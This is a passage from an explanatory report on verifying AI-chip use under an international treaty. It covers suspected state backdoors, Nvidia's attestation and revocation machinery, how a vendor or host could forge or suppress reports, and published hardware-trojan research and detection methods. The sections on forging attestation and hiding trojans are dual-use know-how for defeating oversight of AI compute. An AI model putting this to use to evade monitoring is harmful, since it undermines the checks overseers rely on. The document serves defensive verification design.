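The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977, raised similar suspicions. According to the UC San Diego slides, the NSA cut the key in IBM's design from 64 bits to 56, which left 256 times fewer keys to try, and changed the S-boxes, tables that scramble the data. Nobody explained the new tables, and many cryptographers suspected a backdoor.

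Around 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful attack that compares how a cipher encrypts pairs of slightly different messages. DES resisted it far better than versions with other tables. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, then disclosed that the team had known of the attack in 1974 and had chosen the tables to withstand it. After discussions with the NSA, they had kept quiet to avoid revealing the technique. Accounts differ on how much the NSA contributed to the tables. The short key was a real weakness, and in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine that found a DES key in 56 hours.

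The critics were wrong about the tables, but their suspicion was reasonable. The NSA, whose work includes breaking codes, had influenced the cipher and would not explain part of it, and outsiders could not tell from this whether the agency had strengthened or weakened it. Critics of Dual_EC had better evidence, because the NSA blocked a public method of choosing *Q*. A state that offers a verification device can avoid this kind of doubt by generating its constants with a procedure that its rival can repeat.

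### Accusations against Chinese equipment

In October 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese agents had added chips the size of a grain of rice to server circuit boards made for Super Micro, an American company. It cited 17 anonymous sources and wrote that almost 30 companies had received the boards, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Super Micro denied the report in detail, and the US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt their denials. An investigations firm that Super Micro hired found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by the story and published a follow-up in 2021.

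Such an attack is feasible. In 2019 the researcher Monta Elkins used about $200 worth of equipment to add a tiny malicious chip to a Cisco firewall. But an added chip can be photographed and dissected, and nobody has publicly produced one from a Super Micro board in eight years, which counts heavily against the story.

Reuters reported in May 2025 that American experts had found undeclared communication devices, including cellular radios, in some Chinese solar inverters and batteries. Inverters connect solar panels to the grid, and a hidden radio could let somebody bypass the owner's firewall and switch an inverter off. Reuters's two sources were anonymous and named no manufacturer, and the US Energy Department said such functions might not be malicious. However, Reuters also reported that somebody in China had remotely disabled inverters in the United States in November 2024, during a commercial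 dispute between two suppliers.

The evidence on port cranes is more public. About 80 percent of the large cranes at American ports come from ZPMC, a Chinese state-owned company. Congressional investigators reported in 2024 that some had cellular modems that the ports had not ordered. ZPMC denied that its cranes were a security risk, and the ports' trade association knew of no breach. Makers often install modems for maintenance, so finding one doesn't prove an intention to spy. A modem would still be unacceptable in a verification device, because the host could not tell what it was sending.

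American officials told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2020 that Huawei could secretly enter mobile networks through interfaces meant for police wiretaps. Huawei denied it, and the officials published no technical proof. Britain's Huawei evaluation centre found serious flaws in the company's software, but British officials did not attribute them to the Chinese state. In 2021, former officials told Bloomberg that a Huawei software update had put spying code into an Australian telephone network in 2012. Huawei denied this too. Snowden's documents describe how the NSA broke into Huawei's own servers, partly in the hope of spying through equipment that the company sold abroad.

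American concerns about Chinese chips in general are mostly about what could happen. The Federation of American Scientists' *Winning the Next Phase of the Chip War* warns that China could build vulnerabilities into the older types of chip it mass-produces and use them to paralyse American infrastructure in a crisis. China has the means to try, and its 2017 National Intelligence Law requires companies to assist intelligence work.

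### Accusations against American chips

In May 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China announced that products from Micron, the American memory maker, had "relatively serious" security problems, and barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying them. The regulator published no technical details. The decision came seven months after the United States sharply tightened its chip export controls, and many observers saw it as retaliation.

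The Cybersecurity Association of China, an industry body, made a more specific case against Intel in October 2024. Intel's processors come with a Management Engine, a small separate computer that runs beneath the operating system and that most owners can't fully inspect or turn off. In 2017, researchers at the Russian company Positive Technologies found an undocumented setting that disables most of it. Intel confirmed that it had added the setting for equipment makers whose customers were evaluating a US government security programme. The association argued that the NSA could use the setting to protect its own computers while everyone else's remained exposed.

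The setting exists, and a foreign buyer has good reason to resent it. It is evidence that American officials considered the Management Engine a risk, but they might have been worried about accidental flaws, so it doesn't show that the NSA can use the engine to get into other people's computers.

### Has anyone proved a backdoor in mass-produced silicon?

At least one chip backdoor is publicly documented. In 2024 Philippe Teuwen of the French security company Quarkslab found that a Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics chip, used in hotel and office door cards, accepts the same secret key on every card. Anyone who knows that key can recover a card's other keys within minutes. Some older cards from the European makers NXP and Infineon have a similar hidden key. Nobody has shown that any government asked for these keys.

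Other discoveries are harder to classify. In 2012 Sergei Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods extracted a secret key that unlocked undocumented functions in a programmable chip with military uses. Its American maker, Microsemi, denied that these were a backdoor and described them as an internal test feature. In 2023 the Russian company Kaspersky found that attackers had used an undocumented hardware function in Apple's iPhone processors to get around the phone's memory protection. Kaspersky thought Apple's engineers had probably meant the function for testing. Russia's security service accused Apple of working with the NSA, which Apple denied.

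No public evidence proves that a state has altered a mass-produced processor at the factory. This is only weak reassurance, because few people have the equipment to look for such changes. Crypto AG's owners kept their secret for almost fifty years, until leaked documents exposed them. Dependence on leaks also makes it unsafe to compare the American and Chinese records, since no one has leaked the files of China's intelligence services as Snowden leaked those of the United States.

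Agencies may also have had little need to alter chips. Changing a constant or intercepting a shipment takes far less effort than tampering with a chip at the factory, and a bad constant is easier to explain away. If a treaty blocked those easier ways to compromise a verification device, a determined state would have more reason to tamper with its chips at the factory.

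## Could the maker of today's AI chips forge a report or switch them off?

The maker of an AI chip can have power over it without hiding anything in its circuits. Data-centre chips now come with attestation built in, and the maker openly runs most of the system by issuing the keys, signing the firmware and publishing the values that a correct report should contain. Customers buy the feature for confidential computing, in which a processor runs a program in a sealed area that the machine's owner can't read or alter. This lets a bank, for example, use a rented chip without showing its data to the cloud company. An inspector would want to use the same machinery to check what a host's chips have been doing.

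Nvidia's system is largely closed. Gu, Valdez and colleagues worked out how it operates on the H100 by intercepting messages between the chip and its software and comparing them with Nvidia's patents (*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2026). Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* gives the same procedure for a single chip of the next generation, Blackwell. The newest generation, Vera Rubin, extends confidential computing to a whole rack of equipment, so the processors and the links between chips need protection too.

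### The key and its certificate

A secret key is burned into tiny fuses on each H100 at the factory, and only one security processor on the chip can read it. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes the Blackwell key in similar terms and adds that the chip never exposes the key to software, firmware or the host system.

The key comes with a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia chip. The key that signed this certificate has its own certificate, and so on up to Nvidia's self-signed root certificate. The H100's chain has five certificates. The inspector's software uses its own copy of the root so that a corrupted driver cannot supply a false one. For its network switches, Nvidia keeps an intermediate signing key at headquarters and has further signing keys for each manufacturing site to certify the devices made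 there.

Anyone who controls one of these signing keys can certify a key that belongs to no chip. An ordinary computer could then use that key to sign reports that appear to come from an AI chip, about work that never took place. Someone at the factory who kept a copy of a real chip's secret could also forge that chip's reports under its genuine certificate. Taking the chip apart would not reveal either kind of forgery. A government could order the company to forge reports, and a thief who got into one factory's signing system could do so without the company's knowledge.

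There is no public evidence that Nvidia has certified a false key or kept copies of real ones, but the inspector has to take the company's word that it hasn't.

### Start-up and the correct answers

When an H100 starts, permanent code on the chip checks Nvidia's signature on the first piece of replaceable firmware, which then checks the next piece. The chip also computes hashes of the firmware, known as measurements. It combines some of these with its burned-in secret to produce the key it uses to sign its report, so changing that firmware changes the key.

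The inspector's software then requests the report, which contains 64 records, each with a hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a setting. The software downloads a file of correct hashes from Nvidia and compares them with the hashes in the report. If they match, the chip is running firmware that Nvidia approves.

If Nvidia signed an altered version of the firmware that under-reported the chip's work, the chip would accept the signature, but the firmware's hash would not match the published reference value. Nvidia could get around this by publishing the altered version's hash as a correct one. For its newest networking parts, Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* states that the company both vouches for the devices and supplies the reference values.

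Customers can write their own checking software, but they still depend on Nvidia. Intel, which offers a checking service for Nvidia chips, says that even a checker on the customer's own premises relies on Nvidia's service for reference files and certificate status. Nvidia also does not support certificates from anyone else for the separate security chips that protect start-up in some of its equipment.

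A false reference value would be riskier for the vendor than a false certificate, because it would leave evidence. An inspector could save every reference file and demand an explanation for each new hash. But Nvidia regularly releases new firmware for good reasons, and without the source code the inspector could not tell from a hash whether a change was a repair or sabotage.

Genuine chips can also fail attestation. Nvidia warned customers that some chips of the H100's generation might fail under five versions of its driver because of a feature that repairs faulty memory. A newer driver fixed the problem. Under a treaty, the same fault could have looked like tampering, so the parties would need a way to investigate a failed report before accusing anyone.

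### Could Nvidia switch the chips off?

The inspector's software also checks with Nvidia whether each certificate is still valid. Nvidia's *API Documentation* lists three possible responses, "good", "revoked" and "unknown", and its sample response is valid for 24 hours. Nvidia needs to be able to revoke certificates in case somebody steals a key, but it could also revoke the certificate of a chip that works properly.

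Revocation wouldn't stop the chip from computing, but the chip's owner could no longer prove things about it. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain that in confidential mode, programs may run only after attestation succeeds. However, Gu and colleagues found that the customer then chooses to make the chip ready for use, and the chip can also run with confidential mode off.

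But if a treaty required a valid report from every chip, the host would have to idle a revoked chip or break the agreement. The treaty would therefore give the vendor's government a way to shut down a rival's data centre.

Nvidia could also disable chips through firmware. It usually distributes part of the H100's firmware with driver updates, and it could sign a version that stops working on a set date. The host would have to install that version first. It could refuse updates, but would then miss security fixes. A hidden shutdown function could be triggered without an update, but Nvidia denies that one exists, and nobody has shown that one does.

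Some proposals do involve deliberately disabling chips, including the licensed chips described earlier. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest that reliable location reports could make it possible to deactivate chips in countries under export controls. Baker and colleagues offer a version of licensing that a host might accept more easily. A few of the host's own chips would grant the licences, and the inspector would watch their communications but have no veto. The host could keep spare licensing chips somewhere secure in case somebody sabotaged the first ones.

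### What a host can do to its own machines

A host has a different advantage over the inspector, because the chips are in its building and it can attack them physically. Commercial confidential computing offers little protection against this. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's version, explains that customers don't have to trust the software the cloud company uses to run its machines, but they do have to trust whoever keeps the hardware not to attack it physically. *PAL∗M* (2026) presents a way to prove properties of large AI models with Intel processors and H100 chips, which is close to what a treaty needs, but it also assumes that the H100 hardware is trustworthy and leaves out physical attacks.

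Such attacks are practical. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that researchers disclosed in 2025. Both let a person with physical access to a server extract secrets from the processor's protected memory by exploiting the way current processors encrypt it. A software update can't fix this because the encryption engine is part of the processor's hardware.

The attacks matter for AI chips because Nvidia's confidential computing works only with a similar feature in an Intel or AMD processor. Gu and colleagues point out that if an attacker breaks into the processor's protected area, the AI chip's protection is effectively lost too. A host could then try to read an inspector's secret test questions or feed the inspector's program false information.

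Gu and colleagues also found weaknesses in the connection between the processor and the H100. The system encrypted the content of management commands but exposed information about their order, so someone controlling the server might be able to repeat, reorder or drop them. When the researchers scanned the chip's control registers in confidential mode, 1,042 fields still returned values, and no public document explains them all. The researchers reported their findings to Nvidia.

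*TEE Anchor* notes that well-guarded data centres are harder to attack physically, since the attacker has to install equipment in the machine. That helps a bank that rents chips from a reputable cloud company, but not an inspector, because the host employs the guards.

More difficult attacks involve opening the chip's package. Nertney and Mandakolathur say Nvidia's system does not protect against "sophisticated physical attacks". Gu and colleagues consider such attacks technically hard and likely to ruin the chip, which would deter most criminals. A state with a hundred thousand chips could sacrifice hundreds of them while its engineers learned how to do it.

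These weaknesses may balance each other, depending on whose chips the host uses. In a Chinese data centre with Nvidia chips, the United States could abuse the vendor's keys, while China could tamper with the machines. In an American data centre with Nvidia chips, the United States could do both, so a Chinese inspector would have little reason to believe the data centre's reports. An American inspector would have the same problem with Huawei chips in China, where they are becoming more common.

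### When the inspector distrusts the designer

Hardware security researchers often assume that the designer is honest but the factory may not be. Baker and colleagues consider an inspector who also distrusts the designer, and suggest a remedy for each part of the attestation system.

The inspector could cancel the designer's firmware signing key and take over approval of new versions. This would stop the designer from changing the chip's behaviour later, but it would alarm the host, which would then depend on the inspector's signature. The two states could share the key instead.

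To get reference values, the two sides could together simulate a compliant chip's start-up and record the hashes themselves. They might use confidential computing to protect the host's private code. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that such technology is secure only on hardware the inspector already has other reasons to trust, so the two states would still need some trusted machine to begin with. Malicious firmware could also report a false hash for itself. To rule that out, engineers might have to take a sample of chips apart and read the memory that holds the first start-up code.

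A designer could also publish false performance figures. An inspector may estimate how much computing a data centre can do from the number of chips, their speed and their hours of use, and then ask the host to account for all of it. If the published speed is *r* and the true speed is *R*, the host can hide a fraction 1 − *r*/*R* of its work. For example, if a chip sold as performing 1,000 trillion operations per second can do 1,250 trillion, a fifth of its work could go unreported. A host with 100,000 such chips would have the equivalent of 20,000 for a secret project.

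The inspector could roughly check the performance figures by comparing the new chip with a familiar one. This may miss a modest understatement, particularly if the firmware slows the chip down during tests. A precise check would mean dismantling some chips, working out from the circuits how many operations they can do per clock cycle, and measuring the clock speed separately, perhaps from the chip's electromagnetic emissions.

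Another difficulty is that attestation, according to Nvidia, is typically a single event at start-up. This suits a customer about to send secret data to a chip, but an inspector needs to know that the approved firmware stayed in place for months. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to establish this, including a permanent counter that advances whenever the chip runs without approved firmware, and demands for a new report at random times.

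### Why use a separate device?

Baker and colleagues consider the security problems of on-chip verification severe and unsolved. One expert told them that security researchers had broken every dedicated security module they got hold of. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies.

They argue that the basic difficulty is using one chip for two jobs. Better security can slow an AI chip down or delay its release, and its maker has strong commercial reasons to avoid both. If someone finds a flaw in the hardware, the owner may have to replace the whole chip. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

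A separate device can be slower and simpler. The inspector can buy its own equipment from suppliers it trusts, or run the same calculation on devices from different suppliers and compare the results. The host can examine the device and restrict what it sends out. Some versions would work with existing AI chips, even insecure ones.

However, a separate device can monitor the AI chip only from outside. The links between servers carry on the order of 100 gigabytes per second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. A device on such a link would therefore have to store only samples or analyse the data as it passed. Nobody has yet found a way to prove from such data that a group of chips ran only the declared program. The links between individual chips carry roughly ten times as much data, and tapping them would require modifying some of Nvidia's most advanced proprietary hardware.

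### The case for on-chip verification

The main argument for on-chip verification is accuracy. Security features inside a chip can record the code and data directly, while an inspector using power meters and network taps has to infer them. Baker and colleagues accept that on-chip methods could eventually have the smallest margin of error.

Another argument is cost, since some mechanisms may need only new firmware or drivers, according to O'Gara and colleagues. In Nvidia's own tests of a large language model answering requests on Blackwell chips, confidential computing reduced output by 1 to 7.5 percent. Britain's AI Security Institute has already used the technology in a pilot for confidential safety tests with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that works on privacy technology.

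Chip security can also improve. In the early and mid-2010s, users often bypassed the iPhone's start-up protection. By 2024, publicly known methods worked only on phones whose software was several years out of date.

These arguments are strongest when the inspector trusts the vendor. O'Gara and colleagues have in mind rules agreed by democratic nations, and many of their examples concern American export controls, where the vendor and the inspector answer to the same government. The British pilot also involved willing partners. None of this shows that China could rely on a report from an Nvidia chip in Texas.

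Baker and colleagues therefore propose using on-chip reports alongside separate devices and human sources, though they say today's chips might turn out to be secure enough. With these other sources in place, a report from a distrusted chip can still be useful, because a host that falsified it would also have to make the power readings and network traffic match it.

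## How can a backdoor be hidden inside a chip?

With a separate verification device, the inspector does not have to trust the AI chips, but the device contains chips too, and somebody could tamper with those before either side receives them. Engineers call a backdoor or sabotage built into a chip's circuits a hardware trojan.

Most trojans have two parts. The trigger detects a rare condition, such as a particular number arriving at an input, and the payload does the damage when that condition occurs. Until then the chip works as specified. Some triggers need several signals to coincide, while others count events or respond to a sequence spread over many clock cycles. A trojan can also act all the time, without a trigger, if its effect is too subtle to notice.

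### What trojans do and where they enter

*TrojanLoC* (2025), a paper on finding trojans in chip designs, sorts them by whether they change what a chip does, leak information, stop the chip or degrade its performance. In a verification device, the worst degradation would be a loss of quality in the random numbers that protect its keys.

| Effect | Example in a verification device | Who could gain |
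|---|---|---|
| Falsify | The device signs the fingerprint of harmless data in place of the real traffic | The host |
| Leak | The device gives away the host's data or its own signing key | The inspector (data) or the host (key) |
| Weaken | The device makes keys from numbers that an outsider can predict | Whoever knows the weakness |
| Disable | The device stops, and all traffic through it stops too | The inspector's state |

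*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis et al., 2025), a NIST paper, divides a chip's life into eight stages and identifies three where an attacker could insert a trojan: design, the integration of purchased blocks, and manufacture. A designer, an integrator and a manufacturer working together receive a threat score of 10. Without the manufacturer the score falls to 8, and without the designer it falls to 6. The scores only rank the combinations, but by that ranking the designer is a greater threat than the manufacturer.

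One argument is that a designer can hide a backdoor better than a factory can. The designer knows the chip's inner workings and can choose a trigger condition that almost never occurs, while a factory has to fit extra circuits into a finished layout, where an examiner can find them more easily. Experiments from 2013 and 2026 weaken the argument about factories, because the researchers added no circuits.

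The supplier of standard cells could also insert a backdoor. Standard cells are ready-made blocks of a few transistors each, which design software assembles into a chip. In *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans*, Saravanan, Paria and colleagues (2026) assumed that the chip's engineers were honest but their cell supplier was not. The trojans were inside the cells, so the engineers' circuit diagram stayed the same. Up to 100,000 random tests failed to set off any of them.

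### A processor with a hidden mode (2008)

Early trojans built by researchers each did one fixed job, such as leaking a key from an encryption circuit. In 2008, King, Tucek and colleagues built a processor that could support many attacks, including ones devised after the chip was made (*Designing and implementing malicious hardware*).

Researchers made two altered versions of Leon3, a processor whose design is public, and ran them on a programmable chip with the Linux operating system. The original had 1,787,958 logic gates, the small circuits that combine ones and zeros. One version had 959 extra gates and let any program read memory that should have been off limits. The other had 1,341 extra gates, an increase of 0.08 percent, and gave the processor a hidden mode in which it ran instructions that ordinary software could not see. An unsolicited network packet delivered the instructions and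 turned the mode on. The attacker could then log in to any account by using a password its owner had never set.

The changes had little effect on speed when the attack was short. A short break-in through the hidden login slowed other programs by 1.34 percent, compared with 1.32 percent for the same break-in using the real password. Leaving the hidden mode on all the time slowed them by about 13 percent, which an attentive operator could notice.

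The network packet matters for treaty devices because, in the arrangement described at the start, all of a data centre's traffic passes through the verification device. A host whose own industry had planted a trojan in the device could send the trigger as ordinary traffic, without touching the hardware.

### Why random tests miss a 64-bit trigger

Suppose a trigger responds to one particular value of a 64-bit number. As *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) notes, such a trigger can be as rare as one of 2^*n* input combinations. Here *n* is 64, so there are about 1.8 × 10^19 possible values. A tester who tries *N* of them at random has this chance of hitting the right one:

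1 − (1 − 2^−64)^*N*, or roughly *N* / 2^64 when *N* is much smaller than 2^64.

At a billion tests per second, testers have about a 1 in 210,000 chance of finding the value in a day and about a 1 in 585 chance in a year. The attacker already knows the value and needs to send it only once.

A state could improve these odds by testing more chips for longer. Running a thousand identical chips for a year at the same speed would give it an 82 percent chance of hitting the trigger. But the attacker can easily respond with a longer trigger, and King and colleagues note that theirs could be as long as the attacker liked. With a 128-bit trigger, the same thousand chips would need about ten billion billion years to run as many tests as there are possible values. Testing extra chips also doesn't help if the attacker altered only one.

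Even a test that activates the trigger may not reveal the backdoor. If the payload removes a restriction inside the chip, the next test result can still be correct, and the tester will not notice the change.

### A weakened random-number generator (2013)

Factories control how parts of a transistor conduct electricity by adding small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to the silicon. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) showed that an attacker could sabotage a circuit by changing only the dopants. A transistor with the wrong dopant can leave part of a circuit stuck at one or zero. This change adds no transistors or wires, so the layout looks the same.

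The researchers' main target was a random-number generator based on the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. It produces each 128-bit number by encrypting one secret 128-bit value with another, and the two values keep changing. Their trojan held most of those 256 secret bits constant. In the version they tested, only 32 still varied.

Becker and colleagues ran NIST's statistical tests on the output, and it passed them all. Good encryption makes its results look random even when its inputs barely change. But somebody who knows the fixed bits has only 2^32 possible numbers to check, about 4.3 billion, instead of 2^128. A computer checking a million per second would try them all in 72 minutes.

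The generator also tests itself whenever it starts, by processing known data and comparing a short checksum with the expected answer. The attacker can choose the fixed bits so that the checksum still matches. Intel had left the usual test connections out of this part of the chip because an intruder could use them to reach the secrets. The makers of a verification device would face the same choice, since any connection that helps an examiner inspect the chip may also expose its secrets.

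A second trojan leaked a secret key through the chip's power consumption. Becker and colleagues changed an encryption circuit that was designed to prevent such leaks, making its power use depend on the secret data in a way only the attacker knew. In simulations, the attacker could identify the key easily, while several standard power attacks worked no better than before. The host of a verification device could take its time exploiting such a leak, because it supplies the electricity.

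Becker and colleagues (*Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, 2013) thought their dopant changes would be practically invisible to an examiner. A year later, Sugawara and colleagues (*Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, 2014) made changes of this type visible with an electron microscope. An examiner can therefore detect the trojan, but only by inspecting the dopants as well as the wiring.

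### A trigger in a single extra gate (2016)

Making a backdoor harder to detect by testing usually makes it easier for an examiner to see on the chip. A complicated trigger is less likely to go off in a test, but it takes up more space. The dopant trojan is at one extreme, because it adds nothing to the chip and has no elaborate trigger. In *A2*, Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) found a way to fit a complicated trigger into a very small space.

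A backdoor's trigger can collect a little electric charge each time a certain wire switches. In normal use, the wire switches rarely and the charge leaks away. A malicious program can switch it fast enough for the charge to build up, and the backdoor then gives that program full control of the processor. Standard design checks treat a chip as a system of ones and zeros, so they do not represent the gradual build-up of charge.

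Yang and colleagues had the processor manufactured and described it as the first openly malicious processor ever made. The attack needed as little as one added gate and took up less than 0.08 percent of the chip's area, while a version with ordinary digital circuits needed 91 cells. The attack worked on all ten chips they tested, at six temperatures from −25 to 100 degrees Celsius. None of the five benchmark programs they ran at those temperatures triggered it.

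Five programs are a small sample of what a processor runs in its lifetime. The researchers had also laid out the chip themselves, so they knew what each wire did. A factory employee would have to work this out from an unlabelled layout, which the researchers considered harder but possible. The attacker must also be able to run a program on the chip. A verification device that runs no outside programs would be harder to attack this way, although a specially arranged stream of traffic might have the same effect as a program.

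### Swapping cells that look alike (2026)

The newest of these studies, *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) by Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, examines how much of the problem comes from the cell libraries themselves. It considers an attacker who only replaces one standard cell with another from the same library, so the factory's normal process would print the altered chip. The researchers looked for cells that have different functions but look the same from the back of the chip under an electron microscope.

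The researchers used published images of four chips from successive generations of technology, labelled 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. In each image they located the vias, tiny vertical connections that show up as bright dots. For each type of cell they lined up 50 examples and kept the dots that most of them shared, which removed flaws in individual pictures. They then compared every pair of cells that had the same width but different functions, and scored each pair from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical dot patterns.

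Most pairs were easy to tell apart. The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 for the three older chips, but 0.5 for the 28-nanometre one. The 28-nanometre library had five pairs with identical patterns, the 90- and 40-nanometre libraries had one each, and the 65-nanometre library had none, though its closest pair scored 0.97. In most of the closest pairs, the cells were opposites, so one outputs 1 where the other outputs 0.

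Such a reversal can do great harm in the right place. Dorschel and colleagues laid out Ibex, a small open-source processor, in two of the technologies. They found that three swaps in the 65-nanometre version, or two in the 28-nanometre version, made the processor treat every program as having the highest privileges. Any program could then read secret keys or bypass the checks on firmware at start-up.

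The researchers did not manufacture these chips. The backdoor has no trigger, so it would be discovered as soon as a program tried to do something forbidden and succeeded. Adding a hidden trigger would take many more cell swaps. Sharper images or a different kind of microscopy might also distinguish some of the pairs. The study used only one library from each generation, so it cannot show whether smaller features always make cells look more alike, though the researchers expect this.

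If they are right, the most advanced AI chips would be harder to check than chips made with older technology. A verification device that only computes fingerprints could probably use the older kind.

As a remedy, the researchers told the design software to avoid the nine cell types in the five identical pairs. This increased the 28-nanometre chip's area by only 0.013 percent and its power use by 0.022 percent. An attacker could still insert a forbidden cell, but it would no longer match anything that belonged there. But this remedy assumes the designer is honest. If the designer comes from the rival state, the examiner may be comparing the chip with drawings that already contain the trojan.

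### Why attack the verification chip?

A data centre may have 100,000 AI chips but need only a few verification devices. A saboteur would have to get 50,000 altered chips into the data centre to shut down half of it with trojans, but might be able to deceive the inspector by altering one verification device at the right point on the network.

The signing key is the most valuable thing in the device, because anyone who has it can forge reports. If the attacker is the host, it also controls the building's cables and may be able to replace the true reports on their way out.

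A weak random-number generator could reveal the key without further contact with the device. If the device made its private key from one of the numbers in Becker and colleagues' experiment, an attacker could generate all 4.3 billion candidates and find the one that matches the public key. With DSA and ECDSA, as explained earlier, a predictable number in a single signature also reveals the key. A device can avoid that problem by calculating the number from the message and the key, but this doesn't help if the key itself was predictable. If all the devices have the same flawed generator, anyone who knows the flaw can forge reports from any of them. As with Dual_EC_DRBG, an inspector who tested only the generator's output would find nothing wrong.

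A factory that makes custom verification chips knows what they are for. Factories print chips from master patterns, so altering a pattern changes every chip made from it. If the pattern were for a popular AI chip, the altered chips would go to customers all over the world, including in the saboteur's own country, and any of them might find the change. A production run of a few hundred treaty devices would have no other customers who might find it. The parties could reduce this danger by buying ordinary commercial chips from randomly chosen shops, since the factory could not know which ones would end up in a treaty device.

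Using a small chip also helps the defender. The 1,341 gates that King and colleagues added were a tiny fraction of their processor, but they would enlarge a chip of 100,000 gates by more than one percent. Small chips are cheap enough to duplicate, too. King and colleagues cite a proof that a group of chips needs 3*m* + 1 members to reach reliable agreement when *m* are malicious, so four chips can tolerate one malicious chip. It is reasonable to put four cheap chips from different factories in each device, but not to buy four times as many AI chips. Agreement among the chips protects only against false reports, so one malicious chip can still leak any information it holds.

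### Would a state go to the trouble?

Becker and colleagues wrote in 2013 that nobody had reported a hardware trojan in practice, and no proven case of factory sabotage by a state has come to light since. Sceptics can also point out that the researchers had an easy task, since they picked their own targets, mostly small processors with public designs, and had the design files. Only Yang and colleagues had a chip containing their trojan made in a factory.

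A saboteur would have to insert the trojan months before delivery and guess correctly where the chips would go. Testing it first could mean paying for a secret production run. The saboteur could not remove the evidence once the chips had shipped, whereas an intruder can often delete malicious firmware. Discovery could drive away a foundry's customers or, if a treaty party were responsible, end the treaty.

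Stealing a firmware key, or bribing an employee to copy the devices' own keys, would be cheaper. The attacker may not need to plant anything. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) examined one block of an AI accelerator whose design Nvidia has published. In tests, the block passed on commands without checking whether the sender had permission. Other parts of the chip may make that check, so this does not prove that any product is vulnerable, but it shows why an attacker would look for existing gaps before paying for a new one.

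These objections are convincing for a fleet of AI chips, where sabotage on a useful scale is expensive and many people could discover it. They are weaker for verification devices. A state determined to cheat on a treaty can afford a production run and would know years in advance which chips mattered.

Hiding a backdoor in a chip also takes less and less skill. *TrojanGYM* (Sreekumar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write working trojans into the source code of chip designs. One person with access to the layout files could make the cell swaps that Dorschel and colleagues describe, without the cooperation of the whole factory, and intelligence services have long experience of recruiting insiders.

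## Can a finished chip be shown to be clean?

To rule out a trojan in a verification device, a state would have to establish that the design contains nothing malicious and that the chip it received matches the design. Engineers have ways of checking both, but nobody has turned them into a complete proof. *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023), a study funded by a German government agency, reported that no formal process existed for ensuring that a chip is trustworthy throughout the supply chain. The research it recommended could take 10 to 15 years.

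### Running the chip and measuring it

Functional tests feed inputs to the chip and compare the outputs with the specification. They are cheap, leave the chip usable and catch trojans that are always active, such as Dorschel and colleagues' swapped cells. But random inputs will almost certainly miss a trigger as long as the 64-bit one in the earlier example.

Instead of choosing inputs at random, testers who have the design can use software to look for signals that rarely change and work out inputs that would change them. Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2026), in *ADVERSARIAL*, note that these methods take a great deal of computing on large designs.

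Even an inactive trojan affects the chip slightly, because its transistors leak current and slow the wires they connect to. An examiner can measure a chip's power use, electromagnetic emissions or signal delays and compare them with those of a "golden" chip, which the examiner knows to be unaltered. The comparison can reveal a trojan that never activates during the test.

A small trojan is hard to detect from a chip's power use and speed because small variations in manufacturing change both in every chip, including clean ones. These changes can easily be larger than the effect of a trojan as small as King and colleagues' hidden mode.

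Sensors inside the chip can get closer to the source. *Mitigating Hardware Trojan Risks in the Global IC Supply Chain*, a University of Waterloo thesis, tested networks of ring oscillators, which are small loops of gates that switch back and forth at a speed set partly by the local voltage. Extra circuitry nearby changes that speed. On a 28-nanometre process, the method correctly classified every device as clean or altered. But it was tested on only one standard trojan, so the result doesn't show how small a trojan it could find. The designer also has to include the sensors, and an inspector who distrusts the designer would have to check them too.

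Rivals would have trouble agreeing on a golden chip. The examiner could instead measure a batch of chips, take several apart to confirm that they match the design, and use their recorded measurements as the reference. This method would not expose a trojan in the design itself, because every chip, including the reference chips, would contain it.

### Searching the design files

Popryho and colleagues built software to look for trojans in a netlist, the list of a chip's gates and the connections between them. It rewrites the netlist as a network of identical two-input gates, learns which connection patterns are common in it, and ranks the gates by how unusual their surroundings are. A trojan's trigger tends to stand out because it connects rarely used signals to ordinary circuits in an unusual way. The software needs neither a clean copy of the design nor examples of known trojans.

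The researchers tested it on designs with up to 9.87 million elements. In the largest, 171 elements belonged to trojans. An analyst who inspected the top 5 percent of the ranking would have found 42 percent of them. To find 90 percent, the analyst would have had to inspect the top 10 percent, which is almost a million elements.

Results on small circuits varied widely. The top 10 percent of the ranking contained every trojan element in one circuit but only 10 percent of them in another, which is no better than picking elements at random. These percentages understate the method's usefulness in one way, because an analyst who recognises a single suspicious gate can follow its wires to the rest of the trojan. In one circuit of about 1,000 gates, the highest-ranked of the six trojan gates was 34th.

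Real designs would probably cause more false alarms than the standard test designs in the study. They contain circuits for factory testing and for saving power, which can look as odd as a trigger, and the test designs had no factory-testing circuits. A saboteur who knew the method could also try to imitate common patterns. Popryho and colleagues think this would be prohibitively difficult in a dense chip, but they did not test it against a state's engineers.

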